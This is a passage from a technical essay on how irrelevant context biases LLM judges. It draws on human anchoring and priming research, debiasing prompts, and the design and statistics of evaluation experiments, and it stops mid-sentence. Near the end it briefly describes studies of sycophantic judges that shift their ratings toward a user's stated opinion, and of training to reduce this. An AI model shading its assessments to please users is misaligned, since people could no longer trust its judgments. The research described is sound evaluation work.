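*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) lists the conditions that Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke had proposed for avoiding a biased judgment. A person has to notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the answer to change it. People usually want to correct an influence only if they doubt its relevance, and a source cue is meant to raise that doubt.

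Knowing the size of the bias is the hardest condition to meet. Someone may realize that sunshine has put them in a good mood without knowing whether it raised their rating by 0.2 points or 2.

People can sometimes correct a biased judgment without knowing how large the influence was. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, distinguish two methods of correction. With recomputation, people leave out the suspect information and judge again from the rest. With adjustment, they keep the judgment and shift it in the opposite direction by their estimate of the influence. People fall back on adjustment when they have no uncontaminated information to use, and a wrong estimate leaves some of the bias or overcorrects.

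Recomputation should also correct other judgments about the same thing, whereas adjustment changes only the rating the person is thinking about. If a judge raises an essay's overall grade after a warning but still marks its clarity too low, it probably adjusted the grade rather than recomputing it.

### A reminder that reversed the effect

Much of the evidence on overcorrection comes from priming experiments, in which researchers bring an idea to participants' minds before asking them for an apparently unrelated judgment. Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh (1987) found that people who could not remember the priming material shifted their judgments toward it, while those who remembered it were more likely to shift away from it. This was only a correlation, and people who thought harder about the judgment may have both shifted away and remembered more.

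Strack and colleagues therefore varied the reminder themselves. They had 83 students classify tones and write down the words that came with them. One group's words included some that meant "friendly", and the other group's included some that meant "dishonest". After a number task, half of the students got the reminder, which was a set of questions about the tones and words. All the students then heard about Thomas, who gives a struggling friend the questions for an exam, and rated how likeable he was from 1 to 9.

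| | After "friendly" words | After "dishonest" words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 | +1.15 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |

A perfect correction would have closed the 1.15-point gap between the two groups. The reminder shifted them by a total of 2.50 points, which reversed the gap, and 2.00 of those points came from the students who had seen the negative words. Strack and colleagues had not predicted this reversal. They suggest that people expect negative information to influence them more than positive information does, and so correct for it more strongly. When students described Thomas in their own words, the reminder removed the effect of the primes but did not reverse it.

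The reminder, like the interviewer's question about the weather, contained no mention of bias and no request to correct for it. Explicitly discrediting information can have the same result. In a mock trial by Hatvany and Strack (1980), jurors who learned that incriminating evidence was invalid found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it.

But the priming effect itself is doubtful. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, repeated a classic priming experiment in 26 laboratories. Their main analysis covered 5,610 people from 22 of those laboratories. In the original experiment, reading mostly hostile sentences had made a man in a story seem about 3 points more hostile on a 0-to-10 scale. In the replication, the difference was 0.08 points, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.16. An earlier meta-analysis had found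 a moderate average effect ($d = 0.35$) for priming of this kind, but Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that a meta-analysis inherits the selective reporting of the studies it combines.

Strack and colleagues used a different procedure, so this doesn't refute their result. But if the words in their study also had almost no effect, the reminder created a bias by prompting students to correct for one they didn't have. A source cue could do the same to an LLM judge that was already ignoring the context.

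### Feelings with a known cause

In *The Influence of Attributions on the Relevance of Negative Feelings*, Keltner, Locke and Audrain (1993) had people explain their everyday feelings in different ways before rating their satisfaction. In three studies, people who attributed their feelings to a specific situation were more satisfied than those who attributed them to something general or to themselves. This held only for areas of life unrelated to the cause they had named. In a fourth study, similar to the 1988 experiment on naming emotions, satisfaction rose after a mood induction only if people had named specific causes and labels for their feelings.

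Naming the source removes the bias only in unrelated areas, as expected if people were discounting the feeling. Someone who blames a landlord for their anger has a reason not to let it lower their opinion of an essay, but it can still lower their opinion of the apartment. If naming the source works the same way on a language model judge, it should remove the complaint's effect on the essay's grade without changing the judge's assessment of the landlord.

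### Warnings that did not remove anchoring

Anchoring is harder to correct, perhaps because people can't feel it happening. Wilson and colleagues gave students an arbitrary number, had them compare it with the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then asked for an estimate. The anchor raised the estimates. Offering dinner for two as a prize for the most accurate answer did not reduce the effect.

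In a larger experiment with 408 students, the researchers explained anchoring and asked people not to let it affect them. They varied the wording and timing of the warning, and misinformed one group about the direction of the effect.

| Condition | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 |
| Anchor, correct warning before the comparison (three versions) | 487 to 539 |
| Anchor, false warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
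| Anchor, estimate given before any warning | 745 |

Every group with an anchor gave significantly higher estimates than the group without one, whatever the warning. Judging by the average estimates, the correct warnings removed a little under half of this excess. That figure is very rough, because the estimates varied so much that no two anchored groups differed significantly in the main comparison.

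A more focused test showed that people who heard the false warning gave higher estimates than those who heard the correct warnings. They apparently adjusted in whichever direction the researchers had told them to. Many people also did not notice the anchor's influence. Those who said it had not affected them still gave an average estimate of 365.

A cue may work better if it comes first. *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice* (Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2002) describes work by Menon and Raghubir in which people relied less on how easily things came to mind if they had learned beforehand that this ease was a poor guide, but not if they learned this after experiencing it. In the anchoring experiment, the timing of the warning made no detectable difference. Wilson and Brekke's 1994 review of such attempts, which Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes, found contradictory results, as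 awareness removed the bias in some studies but people adjusted too little in others.

### GPT-4.1 and the instruction to disregard

The experiments in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* are the closest equivalent for an LLM judge. One prompt warned GPT-4.1 to use only the rubric and disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. It also described the metadata as intended for tracking, which is a kind of source cue, but did not disclose that the prior scores were random. A separate prompt asked for step-by-step analysis of each criterion.

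The table shows the results for one summary. The slope is the change in GPT-4.1's score for each extra point of prior score.

| Prompt | No metadata | With metadata | Shift | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1's scores no longer depended on the prior score, but the metadata lowered them as much as before. The averaging model discussed earlier can't explain this, because it predicts no shift when the slope is zero. Something else about the metadata, such as the notice that the answer was a revision, must have lowered the scores.

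The warning made GPT-4.1 more generous without making it less sensitive to the metadata. It raised the score by 0.226 points with metadata, from 3.817 to 4.043, and by 0.255 points when there was no metadata to disregard. Without the no-metadata column, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the warning had reversed more than half of the drop caused by the metadata.

Step-by-step analysis enlarged the shift for a similar reason. It raised the score without metadata by 0.213 points but barely changed the score with metadata. It also nearly doubled the slope, so GPT-4.1 followed the prior score more closely. These results all come from one summary, and another could give a different pattern.

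The warning worked much better on the compliance labels. On the 219 messages that the older classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy by 7.76 percentage points with the plain prompt and by zero with the warning. The interval for the second result is −5.02 to +4.58, so a moderate loss is still possible. On the 222 messages that the classifier had labelled incorrectly, the warning only halved the effect of showing the wrong label. GPT-4.1 repeated that label 15.8 points more often when shown it with the plain prompt, and 7.7 points more often with the warning.

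Combining the two groups gives the number of correct answers out of 441.

| Prompt | No earlier label | Wrong label shown | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Step-by-step | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

The warning therefore prevented 60% of the loss. It also raised accuracy slightly when there was no label to ignore, as step-by-step analysis did.

The warning may have reduced the influence of the metadata's content but not of its presence, which would explain the different results on the two tasks. On the summary, the metadata's presence seems to have mattered a lot. On the misclassified messages, a revision notice without a label did no harm, so the warning mainly had to remove the influence of the label. The evidence for this explanation is limited to one summary and one company's messages.

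### Judges that check their own verdicts

A judge can also look for bias after giving a verdict. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate bias detector that reads the verdict and writes an analysis of whether a particular bias could explain it. If the detector finds such a bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again.

With an 8-billion-parameter detector, the accuracy of the eight judges tested rose on average by 37.2 percentage points where the wrong answer was longer, 9.9 where the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, and 8.5 where the wrong answer had a more cheerful tone. The judges also chose the same answer 7.2 points more often after the answers swapped places.

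The invented majority opinion is the closest of these to context leakage. With the false claim in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the better answer 51.8% of the time. A label from the detector stating only whether the verdict was biased raised this to 53.6%. The detector's full analysis, which included an argument about the case, raised it to 59.0%.

That argument compared the answers on their merits, so it may have done more than correct a bias. In the length test, the correct option was just a final number and the wrong one was a worked solution to a maths problem. The detector was a reasoning model, so it may have spotted the mistake in the maths. A second opinion from an equally capable model might have helped as much, even without mentioning bias.

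Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, did not use a separate detector. They tested two methods on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, using seven biases with 500 examples of each. In the first method, they warned the judge in the prompt about the relevant bias in advance. In the second, the judge gave a verdict, critiqued it for that bias, and then decided again.

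The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on four of the biases.

| Bias toward | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| A claimed majority opinion | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Longer answers | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Cheerful wording | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. The warning improved 13 and made 7 slightly worse, and almost all of its large gains were on invented citations. On the four biases that Yang and colleagues also studied, warnings added an average of only 1.5 points, close to the 1.0 points they found with Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models therefore don't seem much better at acting on a warning, at least for those biases.

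The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors on invented citations, and self-critique corrected 28. Typically, Claude's critique recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The critique instructions encouraged this by asking for clear evidence of bias and telling the judge to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased, and a judge that has to prove a bias before correcting it will miss many cases. Claude's denials resemble those of the students who said the anchor had not affected them.

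An evaluator often doesn't know which bias to look for, so Yin and colleagues also had Claude check for "any systematic bias". They conclude that this general critique worked nearly as well as naming the bias. It did for position and cheerful wording, but for the bias toward longer answers, the general critique gained 0.8 points and the specific one 4.6. For the bias toward the majority opinion, the general critique gained nothing. Knowing the direction of a bias seems to help, as it does with people.

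Both studies could miss overcorrection because, except in the position tests, the bias always favored a wrong answer. A judge that learned to distrust every citation would do very well on the citation test but would reject good answers with real sources. The studies also had no control in which the judge reconsidered its verdict without any mention of bias, so some of the gain from self-critique may come from the second attempt.

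### From people to models

Suppose a source cue did stop a complaint about a landlord from lowering an essay's grade. It would be tempting to conclude that the judge had been in something like a bad mood and had mistaken it for a reaction to the essay. The argument would go like this:

1. An unrelated mood can shift people's judgments because they treat it as information about whatever they are judging.
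2. Naming the source of the mood removes the shift because people stop treating the mood as relevant.
3. Unrelated context shifts the verdicts of LLM judges.
4. Naming the source of the influence removes that shift.
5. Therefore the judge had a mood-like reaction and misattributed it.

The first premise describes a well-developed theory, but the effects are probably much smaller than Schwarz and Clore's telephone study suggested. The second rests on small experiments, and people sometimes overcorrect. There is good evidence that models' judgments shift after earlier items and prior scores, but none yet that they shift after an unrelated emotional message before an item. Nobody has tested the fourth premise with a plain source cue. The warning to GPT-4.1 worked on one task and failed on the other.

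Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Developers train language models to follow instructions and to work out what users want. A sentence explaining that the complaint is about a landlord is a strong hint that the judge should leave the complaint out of the grade. The judge could do so whether or not the complaint had caused a mood-like state.

Human participants can also take a cue as a hint, so the case for misattribution in people has always depended on more than the cue's effect. In the telephone study, the cue weakened the influence of people's mood without changing the mood itself, and in the room experiment even a false explanation worked. Showing misattribution in models would require similar evidence.

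If naming the source failed to remove the bias, misattribution could still be the cause, since people's corrections also fail when they can't tell how large an influence was. Berg and Kaiser injected valence into a model's activations and found that hidden valence can influence a later choice. A mood-like cause is therefore possible, but they did not test whether naming the source would remove its effect.

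### Three explanations and three kinds of cue

At least two explanations other than misattribution could account for the bias. The judge may be producing whatever verdict or tone would naturally continue the text so far (pattern continuation). It may also be inferring the expected standard from the context, since an angry user may seem to want strict grading, and a low prior score may suggest that earlier graders were hard to please.

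The explanations make different predictions about cues. Suppose that an angry message about a landlord lowers an essay's grade, and that the evaluator adds one of three sentences:

- Plain source cue: "The user's anger is about a landlord."
- Instruction to disregard: "Do not let the earlier message affect the grade."
- False source: "This grading form tends to make graders harsh."

| Explanation | Plain source cue | Instruction to disregard | False source |
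|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Drop shrinks | Drop may shrink, remain or reverse | Drop shrinks, mainly after the angry message |
| Pattern continuation | Little change, since the angry text is still there | Drop shrinks only if the instruction outweighs the pattern | Little change |
| Inference about the standard | Drop shrinks if the cue shows that the anger isn't a request for strictness | Drop shrinks, since the instruction states the standard | Grades may rise in every context |

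Of the three cues, an instruction to disregard the context is the least informative about what causes the bias, because it could work under any of the explanations. Researchers have mostly tested this cue, so their results are of little use for identifying the cause, though that hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants fair grades.

Falsely telling the judge that the form makes graders harsh separates the explanations best. If the judge treats this as a request for leniency, it should also raise its grades after a neutral message. Under misattribution, the sentence should matter mainly when the judge has a reaction that it can attribute to the form. Falsely saying that the form makes graders lenient should then make the drop after the angry message larger, as in the augmentation that Schwarz and Clore reported.

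Different kinds of leakage may well have different causes. Pattern continuation predicts assimilation, but judges that work through a series of different items more often show contrast. Inference about the standard fits better where the rubric is vague, as with "production-ready" code. It could also explain why GPT-4.1 stayed harsher after the warning, since a revision notice suggests that an earlier version wasn't good enough. Misattribution would be most plausible for emotional tone, but the relevant experiment is still missing.

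Source cues are riskier for reward models. A reward model receives no grading instructions, so the cue would be part of the conversation it scores. Most reward models in the reWordBench tests did worse when the prompt included an instruction to ignore a copy of the better answer, so a sentence meant to neutralize irrelevant context could itself change the score.

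## Controls and measurement designs

Warnings and source cues can leave a bias in place or reverse it, so evaluators should first try to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt. If that isn't possible, they can vary the order of the items and measure how much leakage remains.

### Fresh contexts and their cost

If a judge grades each answer in a fresh context, an earlier complaint or other answers can't influence the grade. Temkit recommends this for decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring, but notes that batching may be better for low-stakes ratings because fresh contexts cost more.

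The extra cost depends on the alternative. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each of 25 answers takes 300. The table shows how many input tokens the evaluator pays for, excluding the judge's verdicts. The last column assumes that stored text costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Way of grading 25 answers | No stored text | With stored text (full-price equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| One list in one prompt | 8,500 | 8,500 |
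| 25 fresh contexts | 32,500 | 10,900 |
| One conversation with 25 turns | 122,500 | 19,900 |

Fresh contexts cost only 28% more than the list when the instructions are stored. The long conversation is the most expensive option because every call resends the whole history. An evaluator who grades answers in successive turns to save money may therefore spend more and get worse grades.

Leakage can also occur between the criteria for a single answer. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays. When a judge gave all of an essay's sub-scores in one call, the sub-scores all reflected its overall impression of the essay, which researchers call a halo effect. In a follow-up test, using a separate call for each sub-score halved this effect.

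Evaluators should also remove fields that can't affect the correct grade, such as attempt numbers, model names and earlier scores. This is harder with reward models, because an earlier turn may contain a requirement for the reply.

Fresh contexts don't make the grades correct, though. Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale in how harshly they graded the same essays. Averaging repeated calls made each judge's scores more stable but no more accurate.

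### Shuffles and Williams squares

Sometimes items have to share a context, for example when the evaluator wants the judge to compare them. Evaluators usually shuffle the items as a precaution, but one shuffle isn't enough. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, point out that a random order is fair on average, but a competition takes place only once and someone has to go first. In figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average.

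An LLM judge can grade the same items again in a new order, so the evaluator can average each item's verdicts over several shuffles. By bad luck, an item may still come first too often or keep following the same strong neighbor. A Williams square prevents this. For four items, it consists of four batches:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Batch 2 | B | C | A | D |
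| Batch 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Batch 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced Latin square, each item appears once in every position and comes immediately after every other item exactly once. A square like this exists for any even number of items, but it needs as many batches as there are items.

To estimate the benefit, Li and Ding simulated judges using the rating model they had fitted to real judges. The task was to find the best of six items when the other five were equal to one another in quality. The table shows how often the best item had the highest acceptance rate.

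| Simulated judge | Batches | Ordinary shuffles | Williams squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 49.8% | 49.3% |

The square helped a little with Claude, which strongly favored the first item, and made no detectable difference with Gemini, for which position hardly mattered. It requires no extra calls, but the benefit shrinks in larger pools because the first position is only a small part of each batch. It also balances only which item comes immediately before each one, while Claude's verdicts depended on the previous three items.

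Temkit suggests alternating between items that should pass and items that should fail. This requires the evaluator to know the correct verdicts in advance, which leaves little need for a judge. When Temkit tested this ordering with three models, their verdicts still differed from those in fresh contexts, with a $d$ of magnitude 0.46.

### When averages mislead

Averaging over many random orders usually works for ranking, because better items are accepted more often. If the best item is clearly ahead, it will rank first given enough batches.

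Comparing groups of items is harder because the chance of acceptance doesn't rise in a straight line with quality. Evaluators make this kind of comparison whenever they ask which of two models writes better answers. Suppose the two answers in one group have hidden quality scores of −3 and +1, while both answers in the other group score −1. The groups have the same average quality, but their average chances of acceptance differ. On the logistic curve in Li and Ding's model, the first group's chances are 5% and 73%, which average 39%, while the second group's average is 27%. More batches would make these two averages more precise but wouldn't remove the gap between them.

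Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but very different spreads. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time. The test based on average acceptance rates did so 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150.

The proposed remedy is to fit the rating model itself and compare the groups' average hidden scores. In the same simulation, the standard test based on this model was wrong 3.8–5.5% of the time.

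They also tried both methods on a real comparison, in which judges decided whether pairs of statistical terms had a meaningful connection. Two algorithms had proposed the pairs, and an earlier human evaluation had favored one of them. When the algorithms were compared by average acceptance rate, GPT-5.4-mini's judgments matched the human result, Claude's were inconclusive, and Gemini's significantly favored the other algorithm. With the rating model, GPT-5.4-mini's and Claude's judgments matched the human result, and Gemini's were inconclusive.

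The averages are still the right measure for a developer who wants to know how many answers will pass, and for that purpose 39% against 27% is a real difference. The curve would also affect averages from fresh contexts, so this isn't strictly a leakage problem. The hidden scores are uncertain for items that a judge always accepts or always rejects. Gemini gave unanimous verdicts on 60% of the term pairs, so Li and Ding had to assume a likely range for the hidden scores to keep the estimates finite.

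### A full experiment on fixed items

Here is one way to run the missing experiment on emotional leakage. The experimenter collects a set of fixed answers, none of them about housing. The judge grades every answer after each of four openings, always in a new conversation:

- No earlier exchange.
- A neutral exchange, in which the user asks which documents a tenant should keep.
- A positive exchange, in which the user is delighted that the landlord returned the whole deposit.
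- A negative exchange, in which the user is furious that the landlord kept it.

The three exchanges share a subject and should have the same length, so that they differ mainly in valence. The assistant's reply should be identical in all of them, because a sympathetic reply would add a tone of its own. The experimenter also needs several versions of each exchange, since the wording of any single message may have an effect unrelated to its valence.

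The grading request then includes one of five cues.

| Cue | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | The leakage itself |
| Named source | "Any feelings expressed earlier are about the user's apartment." | Whether naming the source reduces leakage |
| Named source and instruction | The same, plus "Do not let them affect the grade." | Whether an explicit instruction adds anything |
| False source | "This grading form tends to make graders harsh." | Whether a false explanation also works |
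| Unrelated sentence | "The completed grades will appear in a separate table." | Whether any extra sentence changes the grade |

The four openings and five cues make 20 combinations. The named-source sentence doesn't mention anger, because that would bring anger into the neutral conversations. Grading with a cue but no earlier exchange matters because the warning raised GPT-4.1's scores even when there was nothing to disregard.

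The set should include borderline answers, where leakage is usually largest. If the experimenter uses the judge's scores to find them, the baseline needs to be measured again in new runs, because an answer that scored as borderline partly by chance will probably look less borderline the next time, whatever context precedes it.

Write $\bar S_{c,k}$ for the average score over all items after exchange $c$ with cue $k$. The main quantities are:

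- Mean shift: $\bar S_{c,\text{none}} - \bar S_{\text{none},\text{none}}$. For the neutral exchange, this is the effect of having any earlier text at all.
- Flip rate: the share of items whose pass-or-fail verdict changes between two contexts.
- Valence effect: $V_k = \bar S_{\text{pos},k} - \bar S_{\text{neg},k}$. A positive value is assimilation and a negative one is contrast.
- Cue-by-valence interaction: $V_k - V_{\text{unrelated}}$, the change in the valence effect when a real cue replaces the unrelated sentence.

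In a hypothetical result, the judge averages 3.55 after positive exchanges and 3.45 after negative ones when the cue is the unrelated sentence, and 3.65 and 3.60 when the cue names the source. Naming the source reduces the valence effect from 0.10 to 0.05, so the interaction is −0.05 and the leakage is halved. It also raises scores in both contexts, but this shared increase doesn't affect the interaction.

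The experimenter should also compare the positive and negative exchanges separately with the neutral one. In Schwarz and Clore's experiments, the source cue affected only people in the negative condition. A single estimate of the effect of valence would hide such an asymmetry.

For a reward model, the experimenter scores the same two responses to a request in every context and records their average score (the level) and the difference between their scores (the margin) separately. Because reward models use different scales, the experimenter should also report changes in both measures in standard deviations of that model's scores.

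### How many items?

Let $\sigma_d$ be the standard deviation of the per-item differences between two contexts and $\delta$ the shift to detect. The number of items needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size $\delta$. If $\sigma_d$ is 0.5 points, detecting a shift of 0.1 takes $7.84 \times 0.25 / 0.01 = 196$ items.

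Detecting that a cue halves this shift takes far more items. The interaction is only 0.05, which quadruples the number needed. It is also a difference between two differences, and if these are independent, their variances add up to 0.5, which doubles the number to about 1,570. Detecting that the cue removes the shift completely would take 392. The independence assumption may be pessimistic, since some answers are probably more sensitive than others with or without the cue. A correlation of 0.5 between the two differences would reduce 1,570 to about 785.

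Grading 1,570 items in all 20 combinations takes 31,400 calls per judge. This is large but feasible, given that Temkit collected more than 84,000 responses.

The same formula works for pass-or-fail verdicts. It would take about 400 answers to reliably detect the drop in acceptances from 60% to 55% caused by the hypothetical angry message.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for new items and make sense mainly when good test items are scarce. If run-to-run noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, it contributes 0.18 of the 0.25 variance in the per-item differences. Five runs per context would reduce the total variance to about 0.106, which would lower the number of items needed from 196 to 84 but raise the number of calls from 392 to 840.

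*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and the Python library in *evalci* (2026) can estimate power by simulation when the simple formula doesn't fit.

### Why 8,387 observations can count as 870

These calculations assume independent items. Temkit had 8,387 observations but only 63 items, so each item contributed about 133, and observations of the same item tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, which measures this resemblance, was 0.066. With $m$ observations per item and correlation $\rho$, the effective number of observations is

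$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{8387}{1 + 132 \times 0.066} \approx 870.$$

Even a small correlation matters when an experiment reuses each item so often. No number of further runs on the same 63 items could raise the effective sample size above $63/0.066 \approx 955$.

The formula may overstate the uncertainty in this case. Temkit also computed an interval for the headline effect by resampling items. That interval, −0.21 to −0.13, is about as narrow as 2,400 independent observations would give.

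Ignoring such dependence seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. Confidence intervals based on these standard errors are too narrow by the same proportion.

The earlier exchanges form clusters too. If the effect of an angry message has a standard deviation of 0.1 across messages, a sample of ten messages contributes a standard error of about 0.03, however many items follow them. A sample of 196 items contributes about 0.04. An experiment with one angry message and 10,000 essays would measure the effect of that message precisely but provide little evidence about angry messages in general.

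### Noise floors

An experimenter has to repeat identical prompts to measure the noise floor, which is the flip rate when the prompt stays the same. Setting the temperature to zero reduces these flips but doesn't eliminate them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The noise also varies between prompts. The judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 80% of the prompts. On the remaining 20%, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

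Suppose a judge accepts an item with probability $p_0$ in a fresh context and $p_1$ after an unrelated exchange. Two runs in the fresh context disagree with probability $2p_0(1-p_0)$, and two runs after the exchange disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$. Subtracting the average of these two noise levels from the flip rate between contexts gives

$$\big[p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0)\big] - \big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big] = (p_1 - p_0)^2.$$

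The experimenter therefore needs repeated runs in both contexts. If the exchange raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, half of the verdicts will differ between contexts. But half also differ between runs in the fresh context, so subtracting only that noise would leave zero. Runs after the exchange never differ, so the average noise across the two contexts is 25%. Subtracting that average leaves 25 points, which correctly shows a large effect.

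Squaring also shrinks small changes to almost nothing. A rise in the chance of acceptance from 50% to 60% adds only one percentage point to the excess flip rate. The mean shift is better at detecting small changes in one direction, while the flip rate can reveal large changes in opposite directions.

### Null pairs and positive controls

A different check is to give a judge two identical answers and ask which is better. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls any preference between them "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in darkness.

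In the main study, two judges compared 102 such pairs under a neutral and a strict prompt, and always declared a tie. The true rate of preferences could still be as high as 2.9%. A judge that declares a tie regardless of the answers would get the same result, so the researchers also tested the judges on pairs with a better and a worse answer. The judges chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time with the neutral prompt, but only 59% and 79% of the time with the strict prompt.

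Results for unusual inputs should be reported separately. In an earlier test, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or blank answers. Pooling the results would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for ordinary text and 100% for empty or blank answers.

To test for leakage, an experimenter could place null pairs after the neutral, positive and negative exchanges. This would show whether an exchange makes the judge favor one position, but would miss any shift that affects both answers equally. As a null test for single scores, the experimenter could compare two sets of neutral exchanges. If the analysis finds a "valence effect" between them, something is wrong with the analysis or the texts.

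The experiment also needs a positive control, a context that should change the score. For example, the user could ask for answers under 100 words and later receive a 400-word answer. If the request doesn't change the score, the judge may be ignoring the earlier turns, and finding no effect from emotional context would mean little.

### Testing for an effect, or for none

Zang and colleagues tested their reward models with a paired permutation test, which doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve. For a shift between two contexts, it works as follows:

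1. For each item, subtract its average score in one context from its average score in the other.
2. Divide the mean of these differences by its standard error.
3. Flip the sign of each item's difference at random and recalculate the result.
4. Repeat this $B$ times, and let $c$ be the number of random results at least as extreme as the real one.

The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of random relabelings and $c$ is the number that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If $B$ is 9,999 and $c$ is 119, the p-value is 0.012. The test works because the labels of the two contexts would be interchangeable if the context had no effect. A test for leakage should count extreme results in both directions.

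To compute a confidence interval, the experimenter can resample items, keeping all runs of an item together. If items shared a context, the experimenter needs to resample whole batches instead.

The 20 combinations allow 190 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5% level nine or ten of them would be significant by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose the main tests in advance, such as the valence effect and one interaction, and correct the remaining tests for multiple comparisons.

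A non-significant result doesn't show that context has no effect, because the experiment may be too small to detect one. An equivalence test assumes a meaningful effect unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, the experimenter decides what shift would be too small to matter, say 0.05 points in either direction. The experimenter can then claim there is no meaningful effect only if the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05.

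With a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 items give an interval of about ±0.08, which is too wide to support the claim even if the observed shift were exactly zero. About 860 items would give the test an 80% chance of success if the true shift were zero. A successful test would apply only to the average shift, so the report should also give the excess flip rate.

### Has the judge changed?

A provider may update a judge model during an experiment. If the neutral conversations ran on Monday and the angry ones on Friday, a change in scores caused by an update on Wednesday would look like leakage. Running the conditions in mixed order avoids this.

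Long-term monitoring has a similar problem, because a fall in the average score can mean that the product got worse or that the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes with anchors, a fixed set of human-labeled items that the current judge repeatedly rescores. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores move relative to the human labels, the judge has changed.

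Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through simulated streams of evaluations. The switch changed average scores by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 streams of assistant responses and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 streams of each type.

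A common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test after every new score. On the assistant responses, this gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li's method limits the total chance of a false alarm about the judge to 10%, no matter how often the team checks the scores.

Detecting larger changes can require fewer anchors. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes, the largest of which moved scores by 133 points out of 1,000. Detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

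Anchors could also help monitor leakage. If the evaluator scores some in fresh contexts and others in the middle of working conversations, a gap between the two sets would suggest that context matters. The evaluator should place the anchors at random, since an anchor in a conversation may itself influence the items after it.

### Rewards that compare two contexts

Developers can use the same comparison to train a judge. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy in *From Constitutions to Control*. A model rated a text after the user said they liked or disliked it. A grader then got a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and checked whether the model's assessment differed. The researchers penalized such differences and trained three models on the responses with the highest rewards.

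With a stronger penalty, the models' ratings depended much less on the user's opinion. The models were trained on poems and maths solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments. The opinion still had some influence, which the researchers attribute partly to imprecise grading. To reduce context leakage, a developer would remove an unrelated complaint instead of an opinion about the text.

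A more direct method is to train models to ignore irrelevant cues. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a prompt containing such a cue as they had responded to the same prompt without it. In another version, they trained the model's internal activations to match those on the prompt without the cue. Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount.

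*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) applies a related idea to judges that check several rules in one call. The reward favors verdicts that match those the original model gave when it checked each rule separately. For context leakage, a possible reward is

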